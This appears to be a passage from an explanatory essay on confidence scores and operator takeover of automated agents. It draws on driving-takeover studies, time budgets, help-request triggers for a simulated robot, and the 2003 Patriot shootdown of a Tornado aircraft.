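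In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, the same researchers made up sets of critical states with different faults. People reacted strongly when the agent made a wrong move in a critical state. They barely reacted when an important state was missing from the set, although this would mean that the agent had not learned that the state mattered. Almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in a similar critical state would have taken control unnecessarily. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method puts a heavy burden on the person, who has to know the task and work out from a few examples what the agent would do elsewhere.

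An operator also could not tell the swell boat from the fleet boat by their critical states if designers took those states from the training data. Both boats would turn north decisively when the swell was high and the sea was empty. To see whether the turn depended on the swell or the empty sea, the operator would need a scene with high swell and fishing boats at sea.

### The same agent in a slightly different situation

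The researchers who found the flaw in the Amidar agent built a display that includes scenes of this kind. One part shows how the agent would do if something in the current game were different, for example if the player stood elsewhere or the board had an extra path. A green border means the agent would still earn more than 75% of its usual reward, and a red border means it would not. A graph shows two measures over time. The first is the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it went on to collect. The second is the distance, measured inside the agent's network, between the current situation and the nearest one in training. Calculating the first measure requires playing the game to the end, so this version of the display could not work live.

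In a test with 18 people, some saw this display and others saw only a video of the game. Those with the display scored higher on an acceptance questionnaire, averaging 4.02 out of 5 compared with 2.67. They also reported more trust, at 3.32 compared with 2.60. The difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), though the paper's summary presents it as significant. The acceptance questions were mainly about whether the interface helped people understand, so the high ratings show that people liked having the information. Participants who had used the display were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform in 36 new situations.

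The approach still suits the problem of the two boats better than a score or a set of critical states. In a simulator, designers could combine high swell with a busy fishing fleet. The swell boat would go north and the fleet boat would go through the shoals, which would show what each decision depends on without inspecting either network. Confidence scores would make the test more sensitive. If the score for the direct route rose whenever fishing boats appeared in an otherwise unchanged sea, designers would be warned that the fleet was influencing the decision, even if the boat kept to the same route.

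Such a test can reveal a coincidence only if someone thinks to vary the coincidental feature. The changes available in the Amidar display included moving the player, adding a path and filling in part of the board, but not removing an enemy, which was the change that had first exposed the agent's weakness.

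## Decisions that must be made in seconds

Designers and operators can study simulated scenes at leisure before the boat sails. Once it is heading for the shoals, the operator may have time for only a glance at the screen. A decision is *time-critical* when the time before the action takes effect is shorter than the time the operator needs to respond, or barely longer. The time needed has four parts:

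time needed = notice + interpret + check + act.

The operator notices the score, works out what it means for this decision, checks the situation and responds. Because the definition compares two durations, the same limit can be generous for one task and too short for another. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students with the Recommender took about 11 seconds to make a correct choice, so they had plenty of time under a 25-second limit but would have had almost none to spare under a 12-second one.

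### A budget for ten seconds and for two

Suppose the boat is travelling at 30 knots, about 15 metres a second, and its agent is steering towards a reef. The operator has 10 seconds if the reef is 154 metres ahead, and 2 seconds if it is 31 metres ahead. The times needed in this table are assumed, not measured.

| Step | Time needed | Left of 10 seconds | Left of 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the score | 0.5 s | 9.5 s | 1.5 s |
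| Interpret it | 1.0 s | 8.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Check chart and radar | 4.0 s | 4.5 s | −3.5 s |
| Take the helm and turn | 1.0 s | 3.5 s | −4.5 s |

With 10 seconds, the operator can complete every step and leave the boat 3.5 seconds to respond. With only 2 seconds, noticing and interpreting the score take up three quarters of the time. An operator who skipped the check would still be half a second late, but one who ignored the score and turned at the first alarm would need only 1.5 seconds.

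Measurements of how quickly people take over come mainly from research on self-driving cars that hand control back at the limits of their ability. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10%. The time includes any looking around the driver does first, but not the manoeuvre that follows.

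In an analysis of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take control, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In an experiment that gave drivers 10 seconds, they took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5. The slowest driver had 3.3 seconds left to avoid the hazard. In another experiment, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking control to keep collisions below a preset rate, so even a 10-second window may be too short for some people.

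A 2-second window is too short for most drivers to take over. Drivers respond faster when they have less time, but they still averaged about 2 seconds in tests that gave them 3 or 4 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers show a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds, and Liang and colleagues warn that simulator times may not apply on the road. But even a driver who responded in 1.14 seconds would have less than a second of the window left for everything else.

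Averages also hide the slow drivers. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading when the request came took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one in 12 would not have responded within 7 seconds, a time budget many studies use.

### Reading the score before the emergency

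Checking takes longer than any other step in the boat's time budget, so an operator under time pressure can check very little. Scores make each check more useful, since someone who can look at only one of six boats gains a lot from knowing which one. But they improve overall accuracy less when there are fewer checks to guide. In the earlier example, an operator with time to check half the routes gained 7.5 percentage points in accuracy by using the scores to choose which routes to check instead of choosing at random. With time to check only one route in ten, the gain would be 1.5 points.

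A driving experiment shows how a display can direct attention in time. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 people ride in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway with patches of fog while searching for targets on a tablet. For one group, the dashboard showed a beating heart whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. Near the end of the 20-minute drive, the car asked the driver to take control 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

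Drivers with the display had safer takeovers. At the closest point they were 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not take over significantly faster (2.09 against 2.36 seconds), so their advantage seems to have come from preparation. During the 40 seconds before the request, the heart rate shown on the display was at its maximum, and these drivers spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in clear conditions. They had read the display before the 7 seconds began, so reading it did not delay their response.

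The display also had drawbacks. Drivers directed 12% of their gaze at it before the request, reported more effort, and completed fewer search tasks even when visibility was good. The experiment tested only a failure that the display had predicted. The heartbeat was based on the fog instead of an estimate of the car's own success, and the car failed when the rate was highest. A driver whose car failed while the display showed 50 beats per minute might have been less prepared than one with no display.

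Other driving studies differ on whether such displays save time. Kunze and colleagues cite an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who saw the car's uncertainty as a row of seven bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without the bars, but took over faster. *Can you rely on me?* (Peintner, Manger and Riener, 2022) tested a different kind of task, in which 49 drivers could enter their own decision to stop or drive on when a simulated car was unsure what a pedestrian would do. Drivers took longer to enter a decision when the screen showed the car's intended decision with a confidence value, and longest when that value was low.

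*Increasing system transparency through confidence information in cooperative, automated driving* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, again found that people tended to take longer when they saw the car's decision and confidence. Showing the decision also made their choices more accurate, so the extra time may have been useful. People could take that extra time with a pedestrian 10 seconds away but not with one 2 seconds away.

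The timing of the information may explain much of the difference. Drivers could read the heartbeat well before they had to act, but drivers in the pedestrian task had to read the score while deciding. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025; Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat study) tested an alert about the car's uncertainty that came before the takeover request. In an online simulation, 60 people rated scenarios with the early alert higher for notice time and preparedness, and better understood why the car requested a takeover. Ratings are weaker evidence than driving performance, but these are consistent with the heartbeat result.

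### Does pressure make people accept or refuse on sight?

Critics of confidence displays worry that operators under pressure will react to the score automatically, accepting or refusing advice without weighing it. The harm depends on the score. With the pilots' icing aid, refusing all low-confidence advice was usually right. With the Recommender, a student who accepted everything labelled "highly confident" and refused everything else would make 65 good choices in 100, ten fewer than a student who ignored the labels and accepted all the advice.

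Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to judge automated advice about uncrewed vehicles. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Showing more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, add that people in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment caught fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter limit. They may have accepted the advice automatically, or they may still have been looking for the error when time ran out.

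Salatino and colleagues tested much faster decisions by asking 36 military cadets and officers to play drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. Participants attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of cases where it clearly was not, and 60% of cases with a moral conflict. The type of case is the only factor the researchers report as affecting these rates. Time pressure slightly reduced participants' sense of responsibility, from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and the AI's help reduced it from 75.2 to 69.1.

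The researchers take the drop under time pressure as evidence that pressure leads people to rely too much on AI. This goes beyond their data, because people can feel less responsible without following more advice. The share of attacks doesn't establish overreliance either, since it doesn't measure how often people followed the AI's recommendations.

However, *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestions when they had longer to make the final decision. People also tended to stick to their first answers. Time pressure may therefore lead operators who already have an answer in mind to reject advice rather than accept it.

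*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most beneficial in logic puzzles, and that people who over-relied on the AI used the assistance differently from people who did not. An average over both groups could hide automatic acceptance in one of them. Most of this evidence concerns advice in general, so applying it to confidence scores is an inference.

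### Four tasks at once

Doing several tasks at once can leave an operator as short of time as a strict time limit. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators respond to warning lights, retune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel at the same time. When the predicted workload rose too high, software either took over one of the tasks or suggested that the aviator hand it over. In half the sessions, a display explained what the software was doing and why.

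With this display, the aviators' workload rose, and they were worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next. Vogl and colleagues had expected the opposite. The researchers recommend hiding such information by default and showing it selectively or on demand. The students with the Recommender, by contrast, decided faster when they had a fuller account of its reasoning, but they had no other task. A confidence score is quicker to read than an account of the software's reasons, though the drivers with the heartbeat also got less of their other task done.

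If an operator has time only to compare a confidence score with a threshold, the agent can make that comparison faster and request a takeover when the score is too low.

### A robot that calls for help

In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared four ways of triggering requests for human help. Their simulated robot dog had to find a tennis ball in a small maze and avoid a trap. They stopped its training early so that about 92% of its actions were right. They counted an action as right if the policy would reach the ball within 30 moves. They repeated this for 200 mazes and set each trigger to request help in the 15% of states with the lowest confidence.

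The simplest metric counted how often the dog had visited a state during training. It performed worst because most visits were near the starting point, so the dog's confidence was always high there, even when its actions were wrong. A metric based on the gap in value between the two best actions flagged 67% of wrong actions, but it also prompted unnecessary requests when two moves were equally good, as the boat's action confidence would at the island. A version that accounted for the spread in each value flagged only 29%.

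The best metric measured whether the estimated value of an action had settled. It averaged random groups of three from the last 20 estimates in training and took the 90th percentile of those averages. The closer the current estimate was to this percentile, the higher the confidence. Used to trigger interruptions, the metric caught 82.7% of wrong actions and left 90.9% of right ones uninterrupted.

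Those rates still imply many needless requests. Out of 1,000 actions, about 918 would be right and 82 wrong. The trigger would request help for 68 of the wrong actions and 84 of the right ones, so 55% of requests would be needless, and 14 wrong actions would go ahead. (This counts every state equally, although the dog visited some far more often than others.)

Crockett and colleagues rate each trigger by its F1 score, which combines the share of uninterrupted actions that are right with the share of right actions that are uninterrupted. The best trigger scored 0.944, but on the same average figures a dog that never requested help would score about 0.957, because nearly all its actions are right. The share of wrong actions caught is therefore more informative than F1.

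Seven people then supervised the dog while playing a card-matching game on another screen. In one two-minute round, they had to notice problems and take control themselves. In the other, the dog requested help by sounding an alarm and waiting for them to choose its next move. It reached an average of 24.0 balls with requests and 19.3 without. People also matched more cards (19.1 against 16.9) and rated their workload lower (47.6 against 60.5 out of 100) with requests, but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. All seven said that the round without requests took more mental effort.

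Besides the small sample, the main limitation is that the dog stood still until someone answered, which is possible for a boat in harbour but not for a car at motorway speed. The experiment therefore supports using requests to free people from constant watching, but it does not test what happens when people answer late.

Vogl and colleagues found that aviators trusted the software more and understood the situation better when they chose whether to hand over a task. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because the software still prompted the aviators at the right moment in the voluntary sessions, and they did not have to watch for that moment themselves. But asking for consent takes time, and an operator with a 2-second window may have none to spare.

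### Missed, needless and late requests

An agent that asks for help when its confidence score falls below a threshold will miss some failures if the threshold is low and interrupt needlessly if it is high. Needless requests become a larger share of all requests as the agent improves. If the dog were wrong in only 1% of its actions and the trigger had the same error rates, 1,000 actions would produce 8 useful requests and 90 needless ones. Kunze and colleagues warn of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Graded alarms can make interruptions less disruptive, but designers must still choose a threshold even if they combine several signals into one score, as the Explainability-Transparency Score does for network alerts.

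The threshold also determines how much time the operator gets. Suppose the boat's score falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.35 over the last 12 seconds before it hits the reef. A threshold of 0.5 would give the operator 3 seconds, and a threshold of 0.8 would give them 9. An operator who needs 2.7 seconds to take control and 4 more to steer clear would need a threshold of at least 0.69. The earlier thresholds for accepting a route took the stakes into account but assumed that the operator would respond in time. A threshold for requests also has to allow for lateness. A request is worthwhile if

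q · s · L > k,

where q is the chance that the agent will fail, s is the chance that the operator will take over in time and prevent the failure, L is the loss from a failure and k is the cost of an interruption. Suppose a failure costs 100 times as much as an interruption. If s is 0.8, a request is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.0125. If only 2 seconds remain and s is 0.02, q must be above 0.5. Once s falls to 0.01, no score is low enough to justify a request, and the agent needs a safe response of its own, such as stopping the engines. A late request can even cause an accident, since Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time tend to overreact.

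Drivers may also ignore a very early request if they see no hazard and think it is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time, but get worse when the budget becomes unnecessarily long. Earlier studies recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average allowed 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

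Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need to take over, then add a safety margin. The prediction would use signals such as the driver's gaze and use of the wheel and pedals. A boat could similarly request help earlier when its operator is busy with another vessel. In both cases, the agent must predict its own failure far enough ahead, and no choice of threshold can guarantee that it will.

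### Explaining the agent before the task

Operators can do some of the interpreting before the task begins. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *Trust me on this*, argue that it may not be feasible to explain every state in real time and expect people to decide immediately whether to intervene. They propose showing people a short summary of the agent's behaviour beforehand. Like the critical states described earlier, the summary consists of selected scenes, but software chooses these for how well they teach the agent's policy. It trains a program to imitate the agent from a candidate set of episodes, tests the program's predictions in situations outside that set, and searches for the set that produces the best predictions.

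A test with 160 people used a simulated car with a deliberate fault. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane its policy favoured a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. People who had seen a high-scoring summary of five episodes were better at choosing when to take over than people who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). A driver who knows about this fault can prepare to take over as soon as the car moves left, without reading a confidence score.

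The test paused the scenes before people chose, so it measured whether they recognised the fault more than whether they could react in time. The fault was also unusually simple. A summary of past behaviour cannot show what the agent will do in a situation it has never encountered. In a pilot study, collisions distracted people from other differences between agents, such as their speed and lane changes. Operators may therefore learn less about the policy from a dramatic scene than designers expect.

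Software can also direct an operator's attention during the task. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested an attention calibration system for a fighter cockpit. During live combat manoeuvres, pilots completed other combat tasks while autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. With the system, the pilots' task performance and trust increased and their workload fell. This suggests that software can guide attention without adding to workload, unlike the aviators' display. But the pilots' tasks did not involve flying, so better performance on them doesn't show that pilots would notice an agent's error sooner, and higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

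### One minute in Kuwait

Operators can also learn beforehand to trust a system too readily. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying directly at the battery. The computer used programmed criteria rather than learned ones, but its operators, like those of a learned agent, had limited time to accept or reject its judgement.

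The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and received no reply. The Royal Air Force inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification. Its communications equipment was still in transit, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

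The inquiry also criticised the criteria for being very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. It criticised the training for teaching Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on identifying false alarms. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. It blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed identification system, which the British inquiry treated as one of several contributory factors.

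One minute is plenty of time to read a confidence score, but it may have been too short for the most important check, asking over a relayed radio link whether a friendly aircraft was nearby.

Whether a confidence display could have helped depends on what it measured. A score for how well the track matched the criteria would have been high, because the track met all of them, and it would have given the crew another reason to fire. A score for the chance that the object was a missile might have been much lower. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 tracks heading for the battery without a friendly reply is a missile, and that the criteria fit every missile and 10% of aircraft. Only 17% of the tracks classified as missiles would be missiles. If tighter criteria still fit every missile but only 2% of aircraft, the figure would be 51%.

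Designers would have struggled to calibrate such a score so early in the war, because they would have needed records of how often friendly aircraft failed to reply. Even an accurate score of 17% might not have stopped the crew. Firing would still have seemed better to anyone who thought a missile strike on the battery would be more than about five times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft.

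A display would have had a better chance of persuading the crew to wait. The inquiry found that the Tornado's flight path was changing, so the system would probably have reclassified it if the crew had delayed firing. A low score, or a warning that identification codes were missing, could have given them a reason to use more of the minute they had to decide. But they had been trained to engage early and trust the system, so a display alone would probably not have saved the aircraft.
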